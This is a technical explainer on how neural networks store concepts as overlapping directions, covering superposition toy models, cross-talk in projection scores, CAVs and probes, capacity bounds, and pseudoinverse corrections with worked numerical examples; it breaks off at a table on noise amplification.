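# Overlapping concept directions in neural networks and the misleading scores they produce

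## What is a concept direction, and how can a score on one concept come from another?

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a neural network's internal states along which the state moves when a concept, such as redness, warmth or falsehood, is present in the input. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, measure how far the state computed for an image or a word lies along this direction and treat the result as the strength of the concept. The method takes little computation and often works, but its characteristic failure is that one concept can score high because another is present.

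### Activations and the additive model

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list. The activation, $h$, is the list that one layer computes for one input. An image classifier has an activation at each layer for each picture, and a language model has one at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). An activation has hundreds or thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the point as lying at varying distances along thousands of directions, many of which correspond to properties of the input.

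*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. It reports that individual neurons, the entries of $h$, often respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection, though some come close to representing just one. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many neurons in fixed proportions.

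The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall the standard example. Subtract the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king", and the result is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender direction separated both pairs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the same picture in general form. Each concept $i$ has a direction $v_i$, and the activation is a sum:

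$$h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n + r$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, which is zero when the concept is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the remainder $r$ to the sum to hold noise and everything else that the listed concepts do not account for, including concepts nobody thought to list. The additive model requires only that a concept such as "dog" contribute a multiple of the same vector every time it is present. The network may still need many nonlinear steps to work out that a picture contains a dog.

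The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a tool and do not test it. Its strong form, that networks represent every concept as a direction, is false, because some language models place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that networks represent some concepts this way, has plenty of support, though whether a concept appears as a direction can depend heavily on how researchers define it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my disc" from "your disc" with up to 99% accuracy.

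The additive model is therefore an approximation that works well for some concepts in some layers of some networks. It is still a reasonable starting point, because misleading scores would arise even if it held exactly.

### The tools

The basic measurement is the projection score, which is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of $h$ with a concept direction $v$ scaled to length 1. Geometrically, the score is the length of the shadow that $h$ casts on the line through $v$, with a minus sign if the shadow points opposite to $v$.

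The cosine of two directions is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Two concept directions overlap when their cosine is not 0.

Researchers estimate concept directions from examples. The simplest method, called the difference of means, is to average the activations of examples that have the concept and subtract the average for examples that lack it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method to look for a truth direction, comparing simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate directions for personality traits. They had a language model answer questions under instructions to express a trait and under instructions to suppress it, then took the difference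 between the two average activations.

A logistic-regression probe is a small classifier that outputs a probability, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit it by choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best separate the labelled examples, and many then treat $w$ as the concept's direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) states the assumption behind this, which is that the weights line up with the concept's direction if the directions of different concepts interfere very little.

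Vision researchers usually find concept directions with the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To get a CAV for "striped", researchers collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, train a linear classifier to tell the network's activations on the two sets apart, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score based on this vector is the fraction of images in a class, such as zebras, for which moving the activations slightly along the CAV raises the network's output for that class.

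A steering vector changes activations instead of measuring them. Researchers add a multiple of the vector to $h$ while the model runs and observe how the output changes. When Feng and colleagues added twice their "outgoing" vector, the model's score for outgoing behaviour, graded by another language model, rose from 45.4 to 97.7 out of 100. Subtracting one copy of the vector lowered the score to 23.2. Results like this are good evidence that a direction affects behaviour in some way, but they do not show that projecting onto it measures the trait. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that "linear representation" can mean a line shared by word pairs such as king and queen, a probe that reads the concept, or a vector that changes it, and that the relationship between the three is not obvious in advance.

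### A high score for an absent concept

Take two concepts, A and B, whose directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. In two dimensions one can write them as $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.8, 0.6)$. Now suppose that the activation contains A at strength 1 and nothing else, so that $h = v_A = (1, 0)$. The projection scores are

$$v_A \cdot h = 1 \qquad\qquad v_B \cdot h = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.8$$

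B scores 0.8 even though it is absent. The arithmetic is correct, the directions are exact, and there is no noise, so the only mistake is reading the 0.8 as an amount of B.

With A at strength $a$ and B at strength $b$, the score on B is $b + 0.8a$, plus whatever the remainder happens to contribute. Shi and colleagues split any linear readout in this way, into signal, cross-talk and residual. The signal here is $b$, and the cross-talk is $0.8a$. A few cases show how little the score on B settles by itself:

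| Strength of A | Strength of B | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same score on B, though B is absent in one and strongly present in the other. In the last row, B has a negative strength, as "warm" might in a cold reply, and the cross-talk from A cancels it exactly, so cross-talk can hide a concept as well as make an absent one seem present. A detector that reports B whenever the score passes 0.5 would wrongly report it for any activation where B is absent and A is above 0.625. If A and B are the only concepts present and there is no remainder, the two score equations can be solved for both strengths. The pseudoinverse extends this calculation to longer lists of concepts.

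A cosine of 0.8 is high but realistic. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares steering vectors for two kinds of sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear about facts and about opinions. The two vectors had a cosine of 0.84 in Google's language model Gemma and −0.11 in Meta's Llama. Feng and colleagues describe their personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, but the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine.

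### Three sources of a misleading score

The worked example took the overlap as given, but with a real network we have to find out where it came from. The field's terminology does not help much with this. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled with a second concept when every image containing that second concept scores higher on the CAV than every image without it. This definition is clear, but a CAV can meet it for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

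One reason a score on one concept can come from another is that the network's true directions for the two concepts overlap, meaning they are not at right angles. Suppose the directions for "sunset" and "goldfish" in an image classifier have a cosine of 0.3. A sunset at strength 1 then adds 0.3 to the goldfish score, even if the concepts are unrelated and no photograph shows both. Elhage and colleagues expect small errors of this sort wherever a network is in superposition, meaning it represents more features than it has dimensions, because the directions then cannot all be at right angles. Better labels and more examples do not remove the error, because even a perfectly estimated direction produces it.

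When two concepts often occur together, the network may keep them apart while the researcher's estimate mixes them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties both appear mostly in pictures of men, and their CAVs come out similar.

A direction estimated by the difference of means can include a second concept that often appears with the first. Suppose that the true directions for beard and necktie are at right angles, that each concept has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent, and that 60% of bearded faces appear with a necktie, compared with 10% of the others. The average activation with a beard then contains $v_{\text{beard}} + 0.6\,v_{\text{tie}}$, and the average without one contains $0.1\,v_{\text{tie}}$. Subtracting leaves $v_{\text{beard}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{tie}}$.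 Scaled to length 1, this "beard" direction gives a clean-shaven man in a necktie a beard score of about 0.45. If neckties were equally common in both groups, the necktie terms would cancel, leaving only $v_{\text{beard}}$. Balancing the data would not remove the overlap if the true directions were not at right angles.

Text has the same problem. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. Most variables in medical data correlate with others. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) warn that when a network relies on a patient's sex, the usual methods can also assign high importance to income or body-mass index, because these vary with sex in the data used for the audit.

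Sometimes, though, the second concept really is present because the first causes or implies it. In the same celebrity photographs, the CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" lie close together. Erogullari and colleagues rightly attribute this to co-occurrence, but a smile also lifts the cheeks and tends to part the lips. A high score for "high cheekbones" on a smiling face is therefore partly right, even if the person's cheekbones look ordinary at rest. Implication is stricter than causation, because every mammal is an animal and a text about a dog should therefore score high on both "mammal" and "animal". When one concept excludes another, the relationship is negative. A shape that is red all over is not blue, so a direction fitted to "red" may well point away from "blue".

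Balancing the data has limited use against this kind of dependence. We can look for photographs of smiling faces with flat cheeks, but no photograph shows a mammal that is not an animal. Park and colleagues draw this distinction in their theory by calling two concepts causally separable when each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Changing English to French is separable from changing male to female, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but not from changing English to Russian, since one word cannot undergo both changes. When concepts depend on each other, it is a mistake to count two high scores as two independent findings. A correct "animal" score also does not show that the network used "animal" for anything.

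In real cases, these causes tend to occur together. Kim and colleagues noted in 2017 that the CAVs for brown hair and black hair are far from orthogonal, and considered this natural and even useful for fine comparisons. The network may well store the two concepts in non-orthogonal directions. Both concepts also imply that the picture contains hair. If few of the random photographs used as negative examples for the classifier show hair, each CAV will partly detect hair in general. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of these comparison images can substantially change a CAV's meaning, and they recommend checking CAVs against known dependencies.

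Even after two concept vectors are made orthogonal, it can be hard to tell whether the remaining overlap comes from the model's representations or from the example texts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes making a warmth vector and a sycophancy vector orthogonal. Afterwards, the average activation for highly sycophantic text was still close to the average for text low in warmth. The paper attributes this to overlap in the model's own representations of the two traits. That may be right, but the averages would be just as close if the two traits varied together in the example texts.

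## Why do networks store concepts in overlapping directions?

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A language model whose activations have 4,096 entries could therefore give 4,096 concepts directions that don't overlap, but text almost certainly involves far more concepts than that, and every further direction has to overlap with some of the others. Lack of room does not fully explain the overlap, because training could produce a network that keeps only the 4,096 most useful concepts. To find out when networks drop the extra concepts and when they store them in overlapping directions, researchers built small artificial networks in which they chose the concepts and could read off the direction of each one.

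### Toy models of superposition

Several researchers had suggested before 2022 that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a setting simple enough to check, and most later theory starts from their set-up. Each input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, which they call features and which stand in for concepts. A feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

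$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions, so $h$ is the sum from the additive model with no remainder. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ takes the inner product of $h$ with each direction, which gives a projection score for every feature. The bias $b$ shifts each score by a constant, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the rebuilt list $x'$ as close as possible to $x$, with errors on some features counting more than errors on others.

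Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. It stored the $d$ most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, no matter how rarely the features were active. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was active on every input. As the features became sparse, meaning zero on most inputs, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

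The smallest possible case shows why sparsity matters. Shi and colleagues take two independent features that share one dimension, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The features are stored in opposite directions, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present and a negative $h$ means the second is, so applying a ReLU to $h$ and to $-h$ recovers both. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. If each feature is present 5% of the time, that happens on one input in 400. The average squared error is then 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other.

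A linear decoder given the same number does much worse, explaining at most half of the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the features are. Overlap helps here because the activation is decoded nonlinearly, but a researcher who computes projection scores applies only the linear part of that decoding.

Opposite pairs are one of several arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into small groups, with each group at right angles to the others. Within a group, the directions formed a pair, a triangle, a tetrahedron, a pentagon or a square antiprism (roughly a cube with one face twisted). To measure how much room a feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

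$$D_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is $v_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes $v_i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has $D_i = 1$. In a triangle, each feature has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two, so $D_i = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, which is each feature's equal share of the two dimensions. The shapes resemble solutions to an old physics problem about spreading electric charges over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

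Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active at a time on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had directions with almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks stored a larger share of the features, and above a critical width, roughly proportional to the number of features active at a time, they stored all of them. When some features occurred more often than others, the common ones got directions first. If real networks behave similarly, a rare concept may have no direction of its own in a narrow layer, and any score a researcher assigns to it must then come from something else.

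### Three features in a plane

The split of a score into signal, cross-talk and remainder holds for any readout vector $u_i$, whether or not it equals the concept direction $v_i$:

$$u_i \cdot h = \underbrace{a_i\,(u_i \cdot v_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(u_i \cdot v_j)}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{u_i \cdot r}_{\text{remainder}}$$

For a projection score, $u_i$ is $v_i$ at length 1, so the signal is simply $a_i$.

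In another example, three concept directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a cosine of −0.5. There is no remainder, and every concept present has strength 1.

| Concepts present | Projection scores (A, B, C) | Scores after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

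With one concept present, the ReLU removes the cross-talk and recovers the input exactly. With two, the output contains the right concepts at half their strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could tell the two inputs apart. Inputs with two or three concepts are rare when the concepts are sparse.

The ReLU removes only negative cross-talk. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31, so an active feature with a true score of 1 gives each neighbour a false score of about 0.31. A bias of −0.31 reduces the false scores to zero, but it also lowers the true score to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that the trained networks had small negative biases of this kind, and longer feature directions that made up for the loss.

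The projection score in the middle column is calculated before any of this filtering, so it includes cross-talk. B's score of −0.5 and a neighbour's 0.31 in the pentagon are both cross-talk, not signs that the activation contains the opposite of B or a trace of the neighbour. The later layers of a real network also apply biases and nonlinear functions, so they may filter out cross-talk that a researcher's score includes.

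The overlap can harm the network even with filtering. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to cause errors.

### The size of random cross-talk

Cosines of −0.5 and 0.31 are large because these spaces have so few dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions can be nearly perpendicular, and cross-talk becomes a sum of many small contributions.

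Its size follows from a short calculation. Draw a direction $v_j$ of length 1 at random in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its $d$ entries add up to 1, so each has an average of $1/d$. No axis is special for a random direction, so the same holds along the line through another direction $v_i$, which means that $v_i \cdot v_j$ has an average of 0 and an average square of $1/d$. If $k$ other concepts are active at strength 1, the cross-talk on concept $i$ is a sum of $k$ such numbers. Their signs are independent, so the average squares add up to $k/d$. The typical size of the cross-talk, its standard deviation, is then

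$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \qquad \text{for example} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{100}{4096}} = \frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution for random directions. The scores of absent concepts follow a bell curve of this width, apart from a small adjustment for the length of the activation. If the strengths differ, $k$ becomes the sum of their squares, so one concept at strength 5 counts as much as 25 at strength 1.

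A spread of 0.16 is small next to a true score of 1, so it rarely matters to someone checking one concept chosen in advance. It matters more when someone scores an activation on 100,000 directions and looks at the top of the list. With this bell curve, about 70 directions would score above 0.5 even if all of those concepts were absent, and the highest score would likely be around 0.7.

Training cannot improve much on random directions. Guo and colleagues use a known lower limit of $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$ on the average squared overlap of $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions. With 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement would reduce the spread from 0.156 to 0.153.

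Related concepts can overlap far more than unrelated ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, while the two sycophancy vectors in Gemma had a cosine of 0.84. One active concept with that much overlap shifts a score by more than five times the spread that 100 unrelated concepts produce together.

Large overlaps also add up, while the small overlaps between unrelated concepts mostly cancel. Ten unrelated concepts give the score a spread of about 0.05, but ten concepts that each have a cosine of 0.3 with the one a researcher is measuring add 3 to its score, three times as much as the measured concept would add at full strength. Averaging over many inputs shrinks the random part, since different inputs contain different unrelated concepts, but it doesn't shrink the contribution of a related concept that appears in every input.

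### Storing features and reading them

The number of features that fit in a layer depends on how they must be recoverable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storage from linear access. Storage requires only that some method, however complicated, can recover from the activation which features are present and how strongly. Linear access requires a fixed readout vector for each feature, whose inner product with the activation is within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the feature's strength. In both cases, the method must work for every input with at most $k$ of the $n$ features active.

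A network can store many more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once. Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero lists from a few measurements, show that about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough to store $n$ features when at most $k$ are active at once. For linear access, where each feature is read with a linear function, Garg and colleagues proved that about $k^2 \log n$ dimensions are enough and that at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ are necessary. With a million features and 100 active at once, the formulas give about 900 dimensions for storage and between 20,000 and 140,000 for linear access. These figures leave out constant factors, so only the size of the gap between them is informative. Even under linear access, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if $k$ is fixed, but raising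 $k$ requires many more dimensions.

The gap arises because cross-talk adds up on a fixed readout vector. Suppose no readout vector has an inner product larger than $\mu$ with another feature's direction. If $k$ features are active and their contributions all have the same sign, the error can reach $k\mu$, so keeping it below $\epsilon$ requires $\mu < \epsilon/k$. Fitting $n$ directions with overlaps of at most $\mu$ takes about $(\log n)/\mu^2$ dimensions, which becomes $k^2(\log n)/\epsilon^2$ when $\mu = \epsilon/k$.

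Garg and colleagues then show that a better arrangement of the directions would not help much. With too few dimensions, some readout vector always has sizeable inner products of the same sign with $k$ other features, and an input containing only those features gives a false reading. A nonlinear decoder avoids this error because it estimates all the features together. It can find the combination with the smallest total strength that adds up to the observed activation.

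Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout barely changes the requirement, because a ReLU cannot reverse the order of two scores. If a feature scores higher on an input where it is absent than on one where it is present, no threshold can classify both inputs correctly. The triangle does not contradict this, because it works when one concept is active at a time, while the bound covers every combination of up to $k$ concepts.

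Most of those combinations never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead for readings that are right with high probability when the feature directions are random. Contributions of mixed sign then grow like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, as in the calculation above, and dimensions in proportion to $k \log n$ are enough. With no noise, and allowing a failure probability of $\delta$, the condition is

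$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

By this estimate, about 3,100 dimensions are enough to keep every score within 0.5 of the truth with 99% probability when 20 out of a million features are active. Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, closely matched a slightly sharper version of the estimate when failures were rare.

Failures can also cluster. Li and colleagues studied a layer that has to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. Each feature's score is used in many pairs, so if one score happens to be misleading, it can cause many wrong answers at once. Rare inputs can therefore produce many errors while nearly all inputs produce none.

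It is unclear which of these bounds better describes a real network, because related concepts tend to appear together in a text. A report of a criminal trial, for example, mentions judges, juries and verdicts. If their directions overlap positively, the contributions add up much as they do in the worst case. The estimates for random directions are therefore probably too optimistic for closely related concepts, which are often the ones researchers want to tell apart.

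None of the bounds requires the feature directions to be at right angles to each other. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the "cat" and "happy" directions may overlap, and the "cat" readout still works perfectly if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction. They also construct a case in which linear reading succeeds although all the feature directions are nearly parallel, because the directions share a large common component that is at right angles to the readouts. A projection score uses the concept's own direction as the readout, so the readout can't be chosen to avoid interference in this way. Least squares is one way to compute better readouts when the directions are known.

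### When overlap helps

So far, overlap has been a drawback of storing more features. This is the case when features occur independently, as they did in the main experiments of Elhage and colleagues, who also ran a few tests with features that occur together. Training placed such features at right angles when there was room and side by side when there was not. With even less room, it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

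Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial features with words. They listed the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared. They trained the ReLU network described above on about 1.6 million such lists. This gave them correlations from real text while they still knew exactly what the features were.

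The rebuilt value for the word "Christmas" is the sum of a contribution from "Christmas" itself and contributions from words with overlapping directions, such as "December". The two words often appear together in Wikipedia articles, so the extra contribution from "December" usually moves the value toward the correct one. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The contributions from all twelve months almost cancel out, so a passage that lists every month does not produce a false "Christmas".

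Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of the squared weights, encourages a network to keep only the top $d$ principal components, the combinations of words that account for most of the variation in the data. In a network with $d$ dimensions, the squared weights then add up to only $d$. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter out cross-talk instead needs a direction of length about 1 for every word, so with 10,000 words its squared weights add up to about 10,000, which is 50 times more if the network has 200 dimensions. Keeping only the principal components works to the extent that words are correlated, and it gives correlated words similar directions.

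The trained networks fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered into groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay at that width brought them back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months lay around a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. No two months were at right angles, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and calendar circles both with text from a different source and in a small two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models.

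When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network rebuilt almost none of it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it. Most of the evidence for "Beatles" therefore came from other words, such as the band members' surnames. A passage that has those words but never names the band will also raise the "Beatles" score, which makes the score misleading. The network's bias and ReLU largely remove this false positive, but it remains when a researcher simply projects onto the "Beatles" direction.

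Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance clustered with words of similar meaning, so a direction's closeness to those of related concepts is weak evidence that the network stores that particular concept.

The network still needed filtering alongside constructive overlap. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed the nonlinearity. Prieto and colleagues do not have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates, and lists of words leave out almost everything else about a text. Still, the experiment shows that co-occurrence in the training data can move the network's own directions closer together, and balancing a researcher's labelled examples will not undo that.

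### Incidental and structural overlap

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of overlap. In incidental interference, concepts that rarely occur together share dimensions, which saves space. Marine biology and abstract algebra hardly ever appear in the same text, so a network can use the same dimensions for both with little harm to its performance. In structural interference, concepts share dimensions because they are related. For example, the days of the week may lie around a circle because Monday comes between Sunday and Tuesday.

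Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The hand signs overlap with each other, as do the sides of the coin, but the two games do not interfere with each other. A method that returns five separate directions loses this grouping. Ivanov and colleagues recover the grouping from the matrix $WW^{\top}$, which does not depend on the order of the concepts. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, are 1.5 in the plane of the hand signs and 2 along the line of the coin.

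Structural overlap can arise even without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest cities. No pair appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to learn from. The city vectors still formed a map, since knowing the coordinates makes the task easy. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of each vector that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that part. This is good evidence that the network was using the map.

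Researchers cannot tell from the angles alone which kind of overlap they are looking at. The directions for rock, paper and scissors form the same triangle as the three unrelated features in a plane, with a cosine of −0.5 between every pair, and projection scores contain the same cross-talk in both cases. Correcting for the cross-talk loses nothing of interest when the features are unrelated, but treating the three hand signs as independent directions discards the relationship between them. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as how often the concepts occur together in the training data or how removing the shared dimensions affects the network's performance.

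## How large is the error in a projection, and what does the pseudoinverse repair?

A researcher who knows the concept directions also knows how much cross-talk a given amount of each concept produces, so they should be able to subtract it from the projection scores. Doing this for a whole list of concepts takes some matrix algebra. The corrected scores are exact if the additive model holds and there is no remainder. If the remainder is large or the list is badly chosen, they can be less accurate than the original scores.

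### The Gram matrix

Write the $k$ listed directions, each of length 1, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and write the strengths of the concepts as a list $a$. The additive model becomes $h = Va + r$. Taking the inner product of $h$ with every column gives all the projection scores at once:

$$p = V^{\top}h = V^{\top}Va + V^{\top}r = Ga + V^{\top}r$$

The matrix $G = V^{\top}V$ is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the listed directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, because the directions have length 1, and its other entries are cosines. Subtracting the true strengths from the scores leaves the error:

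$$p - a = (G - I)\,a + V^{\top}r$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the directions are all at right angles to each other, $G = I$ and the first term vanishes. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the same point about pairs of directions. It also subtracts a baseline $h_0$ from the activation before computing each score, as $v \cdot (h - h_0)$. Without a baseline, any part of the activation that is the same for every input is included in $r$ and adds a constant to each score.

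For the two concepts with a cosine of 0.8, the sum of the scores is $1.8(a+b)$ and their difference is $0.2(a-b)$, apart from the remainder. Projection overstates the concepts' total strength by 80% and shrinks the gap between them to a fifth of its true size. The scores of two closely related concepts can therefore rise and fall together even when their strengths are moving apart.

The error in a concept's score depends on what else the activation contains. If eleven concept directions all have a cosine of 0.3 with one another, a concept's score is exact when that concept is present alone and 3 too high when all eleven are present at strength 1.

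### Solving for the strengths

If no listed direction is a combination of the others, $G$ has an inverse, and multiplying the scores by it gives the pseudoinverse coefficients:

$$c = (V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}h = a + G^{-1}V^{\top}r$$

These are the least-squares amounts of the listed directions, meaning the amounts that bring the directions' weighted sum closest to $h$. They equal the true strengths when there is no remainder. Otherwise, $G^{-1}$ also acts on the remainder, which causes most of the method's problems.

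The same relationship holds in regression. *Explanation of multicollinearity using the decomposition theorem of ordinary linear regression models* (Wu, 2021) shows that the coefficients from fitting one variable at a time equal a matrix of overlaps multiplied by the coefficients from fitting all the variables together. With two variables, the joint fit splits the fitted vector into two sides of a parallelogram. The separate fits drop a perpendicular from the far corner onto the line along each of those sides, so the two methods agree only if the parallelogram is a rectangle.

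For a cosine of 0.8, the inverse is

$$G^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the coefficients are

$$c_A = \frac{p_A - 0.8\,p_B}{0.36} \qquad\qquad c_B = \frac{p_B - 0.8\,p_A}{0.36}$$

An activation that contains only A has scores of 1 and 0.8. The formulas turn these into $(1 - 0.64)/0.36 = 1$ for A and $(0.8 - 0.8)/0.36 = 0$ for B. An activation that contains only B at strength 0.8 has scores of 0.64 and 0.8, which become 0 and 0.8. B's projection score is the same in both activations, but the formulas give the right coefficient in each. They also recover a negative B that cross-talk had hidden, turning scores of 0.36 and 0 into 1 and −0.8.

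Each coefficient is still an inner product of $h$ with a fixed vector, which mathematicians call a dual vector. A concept's dual vector gives 1 on its own direction and 0 on every other listed direction. To build the one for B, take $v_B = (0.8, 0.6)$ and remove the part that lies along $v_A = (1, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0.6)$. Then stretch it until its inner product with $v_B$ is 1:

$$u_A = (1, -1.33) \qquad\qquad u_B = (0, 1.67)$$

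The vector $u_B$ is at right angles to $v_A$, so changing the amount of A doesn't change B's coefficient. It is also 53 degrees away from B's own direction, whose strength it measures. Adding a concept to the list generally changes the dual vectors of all the others, so a coefficient for "warmth" is meaningful only relative to the rest of the list. A trained detector also tilts away from competing concepts, but the tilt depends on how the concepts vary in the training examples as well as on their directions.

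*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* uses these coefficients as coordinates for steering, including with two trait vectors, "coordination" and "power", that have a correlation of 0.87. The method finds $k$ perpendicular axes that span the listed directions, solves a small $k \times k$ system along those axes, and then adds back the rest of the activation unchanged. This gives each listed direction its own coordinate. The same is true for any linearly independent directions, including random vectors, so it is not evidence that the traits are independent in the model.

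The pseudoinverse also relies on the estimated directions being correct. In the earlier photographs, 60% of bearded faces and 10% of the others appear with a necktie, while the network's own directions for the two concepts are at right angles. If a fifth of the faces have beards, then a fifth have neckties, and the difference of means adds half of each concept's direction to the estimate for the other. The two estimated directions then have a cosine of 0.8. For a clean-shaven man in a necktie, the true strengths are 0 for "beard" and 1 for "necktie", and projection gives 0.45 and 0.89. The pseudoinverse changes these scores to −0.75 and 1.49. Both errors grow because it corrects for an overlap that exists only in the estimates.

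### The cost in noise

Dual vectors are longer than the directions they replace, so they amplify noise. Suppose the remainder is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ along every axis. The noise in a projection score then has variance $\sigma^2$, while the noise in a pseudoinverse coefficient has variance $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the dual vector. For two directions with cosine $\rho$ between them, that squared length is $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

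| Cosine | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
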